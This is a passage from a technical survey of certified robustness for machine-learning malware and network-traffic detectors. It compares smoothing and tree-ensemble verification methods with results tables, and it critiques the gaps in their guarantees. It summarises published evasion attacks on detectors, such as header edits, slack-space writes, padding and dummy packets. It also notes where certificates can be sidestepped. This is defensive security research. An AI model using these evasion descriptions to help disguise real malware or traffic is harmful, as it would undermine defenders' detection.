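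The experiments used MalConv as the base classifier, with 4,000 votes per certificate and an error probability of 5%. The main dataset, Sleipnir2, contains about 69,500 programs. Its malware comes from a public repository, and its harmless files come from a Windows 7 installation with over 300 added software packages. Without smoothing, MalConv reached 98.9% accuracy on Sleipnir2.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy on Sleipnir2 | Median certified edits |
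|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy was 91% for 128 edits. The median was 137 edits, and more votes would hardly raise it, because 4,000 unanimous votes give 137 and the formula would give only 138 even if p were known to be exactly 1. To certify more edits, the defender has to delete more bytes, which reduced accuracy by almost 13 percentage points at a deletion rate of 99.9%.

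A classifier can recognise malware from one byte in 200. At this rate, 1,000 copies together include more than 99% of the file's bytes, although no copy contains many neighbouring ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that this works because clues such as file size and the frequency of each byte value survive the deletions, and that these datasets may be easy to classify. Their other dataset, VTFeed, was harder. It contains about 278,000 programs that users submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal in 2020. Accuracy on it fell from 98.9% without smoothing to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97% and 86.9% at 99%. Since a rate of 99% can certify at most 68 edits, the headline figure of 91% at 128 bytes applies only to Sleipnir2.

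The defender can increase the radius for malware by lowering the share of votes needed for a "malicious" verdict. With a threshold of 5% instead of 50%, the median radius for malicious files rose from 137 to 578 edits, while the radius for harmless files fell from 137 to 10. Huang and colleagues adjusted the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the share of missed malware stayed around 7%. An unknown file classified as "benign" gets the smaller radius, so the certificate rules out only malware within about ten edits of it.

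The method can also delete whole machine instructions instead of bytes, after a disassembler has identified them. The median radius at 99.5% was again 137, but counted in instructions, each of which can span several bytes.

### Certified sizes and real attacks

Gibert and colleagues object that 128 bytes are too few, because attacks usually change thousands. Malware authors also have no strong reason to keep their changes small. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out that the victim never looks at a program's bytes, so a large change hardly reduces the malware's usefulness.

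Huang and colleagues defend the smaller range with an example from YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for known patterns. In a sample of programs from VTFeed, 83% of the matches to one YARA rule set depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could avoid most of those matches with fewer edits than that. Small edits therefore matter for pattern matching, but attackers who face a neural network often make larger ones.

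Huang and colleagues measured this with five published attacks:

- HField changes header fields that don't affect how the program runs, such as section names.
- HDOS changes bytes in an old part of the header that modern Windows does not use.
- Disp moves pieces of code to a new section and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
- Slack writes into unused space between sections and at the end of the file.
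- GAMMA adds sections copied from harmless programs.

For each attack, the next table gives the median edit distance on Sleipnir2 and the share of malicious files that evaded each detector. For Disp and Slack, the attacker had full access to the model. The tests used 500 files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. An attack counted as successful if any of five attempts worked.

| Attack | Median edits | MalConv, Sleipnir2 | RS-Del, Sleipnir2 | MalConv, VTFeed | RS-Del, VTFeed |
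|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| HDOS | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disp | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Slack | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| GAMMA | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

This only partly answers the objection. RS-Del reduced the success of Disp on both datasets, although the attack changes over a hundred times as many bytes as the certificate covers. Against Slack and GAMMA, it helped on one dataset but hurt on the other. The two attacks small enough for a 137-edit certificate rarely worked against either RS-Del or the ordinary MalConv. The tested version also used a deletion rate of 97%, which can certify no more than 22 edits, so its certificates did not reach HDOS's median of 58 edits. Huang and colleagues call certification against changes of thousands or millions of bytes an open challenge.

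Chunk voting can certify against changes closer to these sizes. On Sleipnir2, 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file, so a typical file is roughly 250 KB long. Disp changes about 7% of such a file and Slack about 14%. Gibert and colleagues' certificates would often cover that much change in one block, but both attacks spread their changes over many places, and each place can affect extra votes. GAMMA's 2.10 MB is about eight times the length of the file, so no majority vote over chunks can certify against it.

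Gibert and colleagues also compared the defences on 500 malicious files, using an attack that combined five kinds of change. The ordinary MalConv detected 33.0% of the altered files. The version with 512-byte chunks detected 85.2%, and its certificate guaranteed detection of 81.6%. RS-Del detected 66.0%, but they ran it at a deletion rate of 3%. They attribute that rate to the original paper, although Huang and colleagues used rates between 90% and 99.9%. At 3%, RS-Del cannot certify even one edit, so the comparison does not test it as a certified defence.

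The comparison also included a byte-ablation defence that Gibert, Zizzo and Le proposed in 2023. It makes many copies of a file, replacing each byte with a padding marker with probability 20%, and takes a vote over the classifications of the copies. A changed byte stays visible in 80% of the copies, so the defence cannot certify any edit at that rate. It detected 25.0% of the altered files, fewer than MalConv without a defence.

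### The 2026 benchmark

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, July 2026) evaluates 30 malware detectors, all trained on the same 2017 programs, so its results are easier to compare than those of the original papers. Its certifiable detectors still use the methods from 2023 and 2024. More recent work, such as Giri and colleagues' detector, has applied smoothing to EMBER's features instead of bytes.

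To evade detection, Ponte and colleagues modified 5,000 malicious programs by overwriting the old header, inserting up to 4,096 bytes after the headers and adding up to 50 sections from harmless programs. The robustness score is the detection rate averaged over attack sizes from zero to several megabytes, where 1 is best. The table gives the scores for four neural networks that take bytes as input.

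| Network | No defence | Random deletion | Random ablation | Fixed-size chunks | Fixed number of windows (DRSM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The defences made the two strongest networks less robust. They improved the two weakest, which still scored low. Ponte and colleagues suggest that sections copied from harmless programs produce many chunks that look harmless and outvote the rest. This agrees with Gibert and colleagues' own theorem, which certifies nothing once the inserted data is as large as the file. BBDnn scored high because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, which leaves out much of the added content. Boosted decision trees on EMBER's features had the best overall result, 0.80.

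The benchmark probably overstates the robustness of the smoothed detectors, because attacking them directly took too much computation and Ponte and colleagues instead reused files they had optimised against other models. But it may put chunk voting at a disadvantage, since the chunk size they give as an example is 32,768 bytes, and Gibert and colleagues had found that 512-byte chunks worked better.

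Ponte and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy, because random deletion would have needed about 4,000 copies of every file. Even with 100 copies, MalConv with random deletion took about 1.7 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, while the fixed-chunk versions took about 0.01 seconds. The certified figures for these methods therefore still come from separate datasets: PACE for DRSM, BODMAS for Gibert and colleagues' chunks, and Sleipnir2 for RS-Del.

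## Certificates for network flows

To smooth a flow record, the defender must decide how much noise to add to each column. More noise widens the range of changes certified for that column but reduces the winning class's votes. A column with no noise has no certified range. Researchers have fitted the noise to the classifier's decision boundary, restricted it to the columns an attacker can set, and added it to the packets before computing the columns.

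### Noise shaped by the decision boundary

In BARS, Wang and colleagues learn the noise from the classifier. They call the component that produces it a Distribution Transformer, which has nothing to do with the neural networks of that name. Its linear version draws a standard Gaussian value εᵢ for each column and multiplies it by a weight:

noise in column i = wᵢ · εᵢ, where wᵢ = t · (shared weight + column i's own weight).

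Training leaves the classifier unchanged and sets the weights in two stages:

1. For the shape of the noise, t stays at 1. The software classifies noisy copies of the training flows and adjusts the weights so that wrongly labelled copies move back towards the correct side of the boundary and correctly labelled ones move out towards it. An extra term rewards large weights, so that no column stays needlessly narrow.
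2. For the overall scale, the weights stay fixed. The software starts t at 0 and changes it in steps, in whichever direction increases the average certified radius on the training data.

The certificate follows from a change of units. If every column is divided by its weight, the noise is standard Gaussian again, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies with σ = 1. In the original units, the answer stays the same for every change δ with

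(δ₁/w₁)² + … + (δ_d/w_d)² ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)².

This region is an ellipsoid that extends wᵢ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the flow along column i. With weights of 0.05 and 0.5 and a vote share of 0.977, it extends 0.1 along the first column and 1.0 along the second. It includes simultaneous changes of 0.08 and 0.5, because (0.08/0.05)² + (0.5/0.5)² = 3.56, which is less than Φ⁻¹(0.977)² ≈ 4. Simultaneous changes of 0.08 and 0.8 give a sum of 5.12 and fall outside the region, although each change alone would be covered.

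The theorem assumes that the original flow and the altered one get the same noise. Wang and colleagues train a separate set of weights for each traffic class, but a deployed detector doesn't know the class of an incoming flow. If the altered version of an attack flow gets the weights for ordinary traffic, the original's certificate does not cover it. A single set of weights for all traffic would avoid this problem, but probably with smaller certified radii.

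### What the mean radius measures

Wang and colleagues compare ellipsoids with balls by averaging each ellipsoid's radius over all columns, then averaging the results over the test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero. The first average can be high even when the radius in one column is small. For example, an ellipse with a radius of 0.3 in each of two columns has a mean radius of 0.3. An ellipse with radii of 0.1 and 0.9 has the same area and a mean radius of 0.5, but it does not cover a change of 0.2 in the first column.

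Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three neural-network systems. Kitsune learns to reproduce ordinary traffic and raises an alarm when it reproduces an input badly. CADE detects traffic from unfamiliar classes, and ACID sorts traffic into known ones. The table gives mean radii for six of the ten test classes. It covers the linear version of BARS and a general version that replaces the Gaussian noise with other bell-shaped curves. They computed the general version both with the exact normal function and with a faster approximation.

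| System and traffic | Ordinary smoothing | Linear BARS | General BARS, exact | General BARS, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, ordinary traffic (Mirai data) | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.164 | 0.421 |
| Kitsune, ordinary traffic (SSDP flood data) | 0.782 | 1.031 | 0.476 | 1.306 |
| CADE, ordinary traffic | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
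| ACID, ordinary traffic | 0.312 | 0.395 | 0.230 | 0.484 |
| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.205 | 0.511 |

Across all ten classes, the linear version increased the mean radius by between 15% and almost fourfold. The general version did worse than ordinary smoothing in six classes when it used the exact normal function, so its lead in the published comparison depends on approximating that function.

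The design of the detector can affect the certified radius more than the noise does. Wang and colleagues varied the number of small networks inside Kitsune while holding its F1 score at about 0.98. The mean certified radius was 0.46 with 32 networks and 4.55 with two.

BARS certifies only inputs that Kitsune accepts as normal, so every certified radius for Kitsune belongs to a "benign" verdict. As with "benign" verdicts on files, the certificate shows that the input is not a disguised attack whose original form lies inside the certified region.

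Linear BARS took 13.8 seconds to certify 1,000 Kitsune inputs with 10,000 votes each, compared with 13.2 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Two much more thorough verifiers, α-CROWN and β-CROWN, took 14,122 and 10,055 seconds, and Wang and colleagues report that BARS cuts such certification times by 99% on average. However, they ran the verifiers at 100 radii to find the largest one that held. Checking a single radius would take roughly 141 seconds with α-CROWN and 101 with β-CROWN. CROWN-IBP, a relaxed verifier, took 194 seconds for all 100 radii, or about two seconds per radius, which is faster than BARS. None of the three verifiers could handle ACID, because they have no bounds for its sine-based layers.

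### A gap in the general version's theorem

The theorem behind the general version compares the original flow under one noise distribution with the altered flow under another, which depends on the attacker's change δ. A real detector doesn't know δ, so it can't reproduce the second distribution. The two distributions are the same in the linear version but generally differ otherwise.

The general formula can overstate the radius, as an example with a one-column classifier shows. Suppose the classifier answers "malicious" except when the value is between 3.4 and 4.6 above its present level. The noise follows ISRU, a heavy-tailed curve that BARS uses in every test, alone or mixed with others, here with a weight of 1 and the exact normal function. About 99.1% of the noisy copies are then "malicious", and the formula gives a radius of about 5.2. But if an attacker raises the value by 4, about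 51% of the copies fall inside the exception and the answer becomes "benign". Allowing for sampling error, with 10,000 votes at α = 0.001, reduces the radius only to about 4.4, which is still more than the attacker's change.

The linear figures are therefore the ones to use as certificates, and the general ones are better read as measures of sensitivity.

### Where the ellipsoid is narrow

Wang and colleagues also used the radii to explain how ACID detects a flood of web requests. The classifier's output was most sensitive to the initial window size in the forward direction, with a radius of 0.052, and to the longest gap between forward packets, with a radius of 0.094. The mean radius over all features was 0.186. The sender controls both features, by setting the window and by waiting before sending a packet, so the mean overstates the radius for two features that an attacker can change freely.

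A small radius can also help detect altered flows. Wang and colleagues altered botnet flows so that ACID classified them as benign, then flagged every flow classified as benign whose radius was below a preset threshold. Linear BARS caught 91.8% of the altered flows, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct. Ordinary smoothing caught 83.8%, and 68.6% of its alarms were correct. However, Wang and colleagues altered the flows only to change the label. An attacker who knew about the threshold could also try to increase the radius, as *Breaking certified defenses* did with photographs.

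### A second measurement at the boundary

*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) refines the learned noise. The usual certificate uses only p, the winning class's share of the votes, but *MARS* also uses the gradient of p, which measures how quickly that share changes as the input changes.

The worst-case classifier in Cohen and colleagues' proof has a flat boundary, and its vote share p falls at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ per unit of movement, where φ is the standard normal density. At p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, this rate is about 0.70. If the real classifier's share changes more slowly, the classifier cannot be that worst case, so the certifier can prove a larger region. The gradient is estimated from noisy copies, so it needs a separate allowance for sampling error. MARS then weights the radius for each column by how sensitive the classifier is to that column.

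The reported gains over BARS in L2 radius vary widely:

| System | Traffic class | Gain over BARS |
|---|---|---|
| CADE, denial-of-service traffic held out | Ordinary | 0.23% |
| | Infiltration | 0.03% |
| CADE, infiltration traffic held out | Ordinary | 0.22% |
| | SSH password guessing | 93.66% |
| | Denial of service | 0.20% |
| ACID | Ordinary | 1.75% |
| | FTP password guessing | 6.44% |
| | Distributed denial of service | 0.04% |
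| | Botnet | 7.49% |

The nine gains average 12.23%, but the median is 0.23%, and the average drops to about 2% without the SSH class. For most of this traffic, the gradient and the new weights added almost nothing to what BARS had already certified.

MARS also offers L1 and L-infinity regions by using Laplace or uniform noise. The best noise differed by traffic class. But each choice defines a different smoothed classifier, so a defender can't pick the largest radius for each flow afterward. Two years later, Li still lists a provably correct L-infinity certificate based on uniform noise over several traffic columns as an open problem.

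As with BARS, the learned region was narrow for some features that an attacker can easily change. ACID was most sensitive to the gaps between packets and least sensitive to the lengths of forward packets. A sender can lengthen the gaps by waiting, and congestion also changes them. Huang, Lin and colleagues simulated latency and packet loss by adding Gaussian noise to the affected columns. MARS was more accurate than BARS by 8.53% on disturbed ordinary traffic and 7.5% on disturbed botnet traffic. This improvement is useful in a real network, but neither method's training procedure represents what an attacker can do.

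### Noise only where the attacker has control

Li starts from the attacker instead and sorts the columns by who controls them.

| Group | Who or what sets the value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly controllable | The sender, precisely | Destination port, TCP flags, forward packet and byte counts, initial window size |
| Indirectly controllable | Sustained behaviour, often by both hosts | Flow rates, gaps between packets in either direction |
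| Uncontrollable | The other host or the network | Bytes from the destination, measures of the server's response |

The directly controllable group has 14 of 25 columns in CIC-IDS-2018, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic), and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022 (smart devices). It includes time gaps between the sender's own packets but not gaps measured across both directions, because the server's timing also affects those.

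This partition assumes an attacker who controls one end of the connection. Botnet operators often control both the infected machine and the server it reports to, so they can set the server's byte counts as easily as the client's. Even an attacker who controls only the client can increase the server's byte count by requesting a larger page.

Li adds Gaussian noise to the directly controllable columns and leaves the rest alone. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, the theorem guarantees the same answer for every change δ that

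- is zero in every column outside the directly controllable group, and
- has an L2 length of at most σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Because the other columns stay constant, the classifier is in effect a function of the controllable columns alone, so the proof only has to apply Cohen and colleagues' theorem to that function. Li presents the choice of columns, rather than the formula, as the contribution.

### What caused the abstentions

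The main comparison used the language model LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, with σ = 0.25 and a certified radius of 0.05. Certified accuracy was 76% with noise on only the controllable columns and 4% with noise on all columns. Most of the difference came from abstention, which rose from 8% to 68%. Noise in columns such as the server's byte counts spread the votes over several classes, so the lower confidence bound for the leading class often stayed below one half.

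The comparison was uneven because Li had trained the model on copies with noise in the controllable columns but not in the others. Training on noisy copies matters a great deal for language models. Without it, LLaMA3-8B reached a certified accuracy of 20.6% on the same dataset even when the noise was confined to the controllable columns, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four classes.

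Li therefore trained other models on noise in all columns. The next table compares certified accuracy for both language models in the study.

| Dataset and model | Noise on controllable columns | Noise on all columns, same model | Noise on all columns, trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 76% | 4% | 57% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 68% | 22% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 82% | 33% | 99% |
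| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B | 4% | 5% | 67% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | 10% | 9% | 60% |

The gap on CIC-IDS-2018 shrinks from 72 and 46 points to 19 and 4. On RT-IoT2022 and for one of the HIKARI-2021 models, the result reverses. Where noise on all columns wins, it wins twice over, since its certificate also covers changes in the columns that Li's method leaves out. (Li's description of the fair baseline is inconsistent. One passage has noise on all columns during certification and another has it only on the controllable ones, in which case this extra cover would disappear.)

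Li had used two noisy copies of each training flow. With four copies, the models trained for controllable-column noise recovered on RT-IoT2022, reaching 76% and 69%, compared with 58% and 52% for the models trained on noise in every column. But using four copies reduced LLaMA3-8B's result on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%, and it still trailed on HIKARI-2021, with 88% against 99%. The amount of noisy training data had a larger effect than the choice of columns, and no single amount suited every dataset.

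These figures come from small samples, usually 40 flows per class, and a single training run per model. Li advises caution with differences below about 4 or 5 points, which includes the lower end of the 4-to-19-point range.

### Randomly chosen columns

Li tested whether adding noise to fewer columns helps simply because it disturbs the input less, by adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen columns. With the models trained on controllable-column noise, the random columns did about 26 to 30 points worse than the controllable ones in three of the four cases on CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021. They did far better on RT-IoT2022, where the default training had left the controllable columns unstable.

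Li repeated the test with the models trained on noise in every column, using ten random choices of columns for each model and dataset. Certified accuracy averaged 72.0% for the random columns and 70.0% for those an attacker can control, so with this training the attacker's columns were no easier to certify than others.

The two certificates still cover different attacks. On CIC-IDS-2018, a random set of 14 columns contains on average 7.8 of the 14 that the attacker controls. A certificate for the random set doesn't cover an attack that changes any of the other attacker-controlled columns. The best argument for Li's choice is therefore the attacks it covers, which certified accuracy at a fixed radius doesn't measure.

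Increasing the number of votes from 200 to 1,000 raised certified accuracy by only 1.2 points on average and 4.1 at most. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.05 requires a lower confidence bound of only 0.579, and most flows were clearly above or below that with 200 votes. The extra votes would help more at large radii, because they raise the largest radius a unanimous vote can certify from 0.456 to about 0.62.

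Li describes two feature scalings, so it is unclear how many bytes a radius of 0.05 represents. With the invented figures used earlier, that radius allows 75 extra bytes in the largest packet under min-max scaling, but 30 under standardisation.

### Padding that moves columns without noise

Li's theorem requires that features outside the controllable group stay the same, but padding usually changes some of them. Suppose a flow sends ten 100-byte packets over two seconds, and the record includes the sender's bytes per second. Adding one byte to one packet raises the total from 1,000 to 1,001 bytes and the rate from 500 to 500.5 bytes per second. Noise is added to the total, which is directly controllable, but not to the rate, which is a flow aggregate.

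Every noisy copy of the altered record therefore has a rate of exactly 500.5. If the classifier outputs "malicious" at 500 and "benign" at 500.5, the vote changes from unanimously malicious to unanimously benign. No number of votes on the original record can rule this out. Giri and colleagues' malware detector has the same weakness.

Li's argument that links between columns only make the certificate conservative holds for links within the controllable group, but not for links between a column with noise and one without. The theorem applies as stated to changes in flags and ports that don't affect any aggregate. It applies to padding, delays and extra packets only if the classifier's input includes no aggregate that changes with them.

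A defender could remove aggregate features or recompute them from the noisy columns in each noisy copy of the flow. The recomputation becomes part of the classifier, as clipping does, so the theorem covers it. Recomputing works for a rate or a mean but not for a maximum.

One of Li's experiments suggests a partial remedy. Li kept the noise at σ = 0.25 in the controllable columns and added lighter noise, with σ = 0.05, to the others. Certified accuracy changed by at most 2 points. Li still used the formula that ignores the lightly disturbed columns, but the theorem for linear BARS would cover them with the same votes. Two hundred unanimous votes would certify changes of up to 0.456 in a controllable column or 0.091 in one of the others.

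In the earlier padding example, suppose only total bytes gets the full noise, while the mean, maximum and standard deviation get the light noise. Under min-max scaling, the ellipsoid then covers a modest increase of about 115 bytes in one packet, whereas the original theorem covers no increase.

### Noise on the packets themselves

The aggregates stop being a problem if the defender alters the packet sequence and then computes the features, because lengthening a packet then automatically updates every feature that depends on its size. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach against attackers who pad packets, delay them and insert dummy packets. Padding and delay add to existing numbers, but a dummy packet changes the length of the sequence, so Gaussian noise alone can't represent all three. CertTA generates noisy copies that account for all three changes and derives one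 region for their combinations. The code archive, *USENIX Security'25 CertTA* (2025), includes functions that solve for this region.

A construction simpler than CertTA's formula shows how a joint region can work. It makes each noisy copy of a flow as follows.

1. Delete every packet independently with probability d, and add the gap before a deleted packet to the gap before the next one that remains.
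2. Lengthen each remaining packet by a random amount with mean b bytes, drawn from an exponential distribution, which produces only positive values.
3. Lengthen each remaining gap in the same way, by a random amount with mean τ.

Suppose the winning class has a share p, and the attacker adds A bytes and T milliseconds in total and inserts k dummy packets. The noise deletes all the dummy packets with probability dᵏ. When it does, only the padding and delays distinguish the copies from those of the original flow. Under exponential noise, these can make any outcome more likely by a factor of at most exp(A/b + T/τ). The other classes had a share of 1 − p, so the winning class keeps at least

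dᵏ · (1 − (1 − p) · exp(A/b + T/τ)).

The certificate holds if this exceeds one half. The next table uses p = 0.99, d = 0.9, b = 100 bytes and τ = 20 milliseconds. Its last two columns are alternatives because padding and delay share the same budget.

| Dummy packets | Padding allowed, without delay | Delay allowed, without padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 391 bytes | 78 ms |
| 2 | 364 bytes | 72 ms |
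| 5 | 272 bytes | 54 ms |
| 6 | 177 bytes | 35 ms |
| 7 | None | None |

An attacker who adds 200 bytes, 20 milliseconds and two dummy packets stays inside the region, but the same padding and delay with five dummy packets fall outside it. Separate certificates for the three changes would not capture this interaction, which is also why Delattre and colleagues combine continuous and discrete changes in one calculation.

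The limits are in units a network engineer can interpret, and they don't depend on feature scaling. But certifying robustness to even one dummy packet requires a deletion rate above one half, and certifying robustness to ten requires about 93%. Many flows have only a few packets, so deletion at these rates would leave the classifier little to use.

The certified region is also lopsided. It covers additions to a known attack, so add-only noise suits an attacker who can only add padding. But when a deployed detector labels a received flow "benign", the certificate must cover possible originals with less padding. Protection in that direction is much weaker, with a limit of only b · ln(2p), or 68 bytes in this example.

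### CertTA's tests

Yan and colleagues tested CertTA on two datasets, CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23, with six traffic classifiers: kFP, Kitsune, Whisper, DFNet, YaTC and TrafficFormer. The classifiers range from traditional machine learning to large neural networks, and they take flow statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes as input. Kitsune and Whisper normally learn from ordinary traffic alone, but the tests used supervised versions trained on labelled flows. CertTA works with all six because it smooths the packets, and each classifier can compute its usual input from the altered sequence.

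Three attack tools produced the altered flows. Blanket trains a neural network to generate changes, Amoeba learns them by trial and error, and Prism models the traffic explicitly. Wang and colleagues had used Blanket against ACID, but could apply it only to feature vectors, because the software that extracts ACID's features blocks the gradients Blanket needs.

Yan and colleagues report that CertTA gives much stronger guarantees than ordinary smoothing, BARS and RS-Del, the random-deletion method for malware, with very little loss of accuracy on unaltered traffic. Some of that advantage comes from the choice of attacks. All three attack tools mix the three changes, and CertTA is the only one of the four methods built for such mixtures. Inserting one dummy packet shifts every later entry in a list of packet sizes by one position, which is a large change under a guarantee shaped like a ball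 or an ellipsoid. RS-Del handles the insertion, but it treats a slightly delayed packet as an entirely different one.

An attacker can exceed any fixed budget of padding, delay and dummy packets, so Yan and colleagues combine the certified classifier with an anomaly detector trained on unaltered traffic. Small changes should fall within the certified region, and the detector should flag large ones. In their tests, the combination defended well against both weak and strong attacks. However, the detector has no proven guarantee, so an attacker could look for changes that fall outside the certified region without looking unusual.

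Packet-level smoothing also depends on a complete list of the attacker's moves. Splitting a 1,400-byte packet into two of 700 bytes shortens one packet and adds another, so the simple region above does not include it. The budget also has to include the packets and delays that the server adds in response to the attacker's changes. The server may acknowledge a dummy packet with a packet of its own, and delaying a request delays the server's replies.

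## Exact verification of decision-tree ensembles

A verifier can examine decision trees directly and calculate their worst-case output over a stated set of changes. Unlike smoothing, which derives a certificate only from a classifier's votes, this method needs no noise, has no error probability and does not change the model.

Tree ensembles are a standard choice for the tabular data used in this field. Boosted trees ranked first in Ponte and colleagues' malware benchmark, and Zaro calls tree ensembles the strongest and most widely used option for flow features. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists random forests that detect malware distribution, phishing emails and online scams.

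### Leaves as boxes

A decision tree applies tests such as "forward bytes ≤ 1,200" to a record until the record reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A boosted ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees, and a random forest averages them. The tests on the way to a leaf limit each column to a range, so the records that reach that leaf fill a box. If boxes from every tree overlap, one box per tree, the ensemble gives the same output for every record in the overlap.

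An attack is therefore a choice of one leaf per tree such that the leaves' boxes share at least one point in the feasible set and their values add up to a wrong prediction. The number of such choices is finite, even if the number of possible records is infinite.

For example, an ensemble might have two trees. The first adds 0.6 to a flow's score if the flow has at most 1,200 forward bytes and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. The second adds 0.3 if the SYN count (the number of packets sent to open the connection) is at most 1 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. The ensemble classifies the flow as malicious if the total is positive.

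| Forward bytes | SYN count | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,200 | Up to 1 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Above 1,200 | Up to 1 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Up to 1,200 | 2 or more | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Above 1,200 | 2 or more | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

A flow with 900 bytes and one SYN starts in the first row. If the attacker can only add bytes, the flow can move to the second row but no further, so the total never falls below +0.1. The certificate holds even if the attacker adds a gigabyte. A norm ball that reaches both thresholds also contains records from the fourth row, so a verifier that uses the ball reports failure.

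The certificate doesn't depend on how the columns are scaled. A tree only compares each column with thresholds, so rescaling a column and its thresholds together doesn't change the tree's output. The defender can therefore state the limits on an attacker's changes in bytes and packets.

For a "benign" verdict on a received flow, the box must extend towards the possible original flows. A flow with 1,500 bytes and two SYNs scores −0.7. If the attacker may have added bytes, the original could have had 900 bytes, which scores +0.1, so the "benign" verdict cannot be certified.

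### The integer program

Real ensembles have far too many leaf combinations to list in a table. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems. The program has four parts:

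1. Each distinct test gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Tests on the same column must agree: if "bytes ≤ 500" is true, so is "bytes ≤ 1,200".
2. Each leaf gets a variable too. Exactly one leaf per tree has the value 1, and it must match the tests on its path.
3. The chosen leaves must add up to the wrong answer.
4. Among all solutions, the solver looks for the one with the smallest distance from the original record, or the lowest cost.

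In the example, let p be 1 if the flow has at most 1,200 bytes, and q be 1 if it has at most one SYN. The total is

0.6p − 0.2(1 − p) + 0.3q − 0.5(1 − q) = 0.8p + 0.8q − 0.7.

Evasion needs a total of zero or less, which means p + q ≤ 0.875. Since p and q are 0 or 1, both must be 0.

Limits on the attacker enter as further constraints:

- A fixed column keeps the results of all its tests. Fixing the SYN count sets q = 1, which leaves no solution, and that proves the certificate.
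- If a column can only grow, every "≤" test that is already false stays false.
- For a one-hot field, Kantchelian and colleagues add a single linear equation: its columns must sum to 1.
- A relation such as "smallest packet ≤ mean ≤ largest packet" needs a variable for the actual value of each column, tied to the tests on that column.

The rule that mean packet size equals total bytes divided by packet count is nonlinear if the attacker can change all three. Fixing the packet count makes the rule linear, so a verifier could solve one program for each possible count. The verifier could also leave the rule out.

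A budget shared between columns is also a linear constraint. Suppose the attacker can change both columns but has a total budget of 400 units. Each added byte uses 1 unit and each added SYN packet uses 200. Evasion requires at least 501 units, for 301 bytes and one SYN, so the certificate holds. A box that applies the 400-unit limit to each column separately would include the fourth row, and the certificate would fail.

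The whole-number requirement makes the program slow to solve, but dropping it weakens the proof. If p and q can be fractions, p = 0.875 and q = 0 satisfy the evasion condition with an apparent total of 0.125 × 301 + 200, or about 238 units. That is within the budget, so the relaxed program can't certify the flow.

### Why the problem is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive total is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The proof converts 3-SAT problems into ensembles. Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list has at least one of its three conditions met.

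Each clause becomes a tree that outputs +1 if the clause holds and minus the number of clauses if it fails. With 13 clauses, an assignment that satisfies all of them scores +13, while one that breaks a single clause scores 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an assignment with a positive total therefore solves the satisfiability problem.

Trained ensembles can be easier to verify than this worst case. The solver found the smallest evasive changes for a model with 1,000 boosted trees, trained to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. The boosted trees and the random forest were consistently the easiest of the seven models to evade, although each misclassified at most 0.25% of the unaltered test images.

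Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted trees by training them on more than 11 million altered images, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The solver had not finished with the hardened model after a day on a six-core machine. The best evasions it had found after an hour suggested that the model had become harder to evade by changing a few pixels but easier to evade with changes that were small in L1, L2 or L-infinity distance.

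### Faster bounds from overlapping leaves

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a faster method, which uses the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, they all share a point. The method builds a graph with a node for each leaf the attacker can reach and a line between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. A possible combination of leaves is then a clique, a group of nodes that are all connected to each other, with one node per tree.

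Exact verification of a single tree checks every leaf and takes time proportional to the size of the tree. For K trees with n leaves each and d columns, the time grows at most as the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. This bound is polynomial when the number of columns is fixed and small, but flow records usually have dozens.

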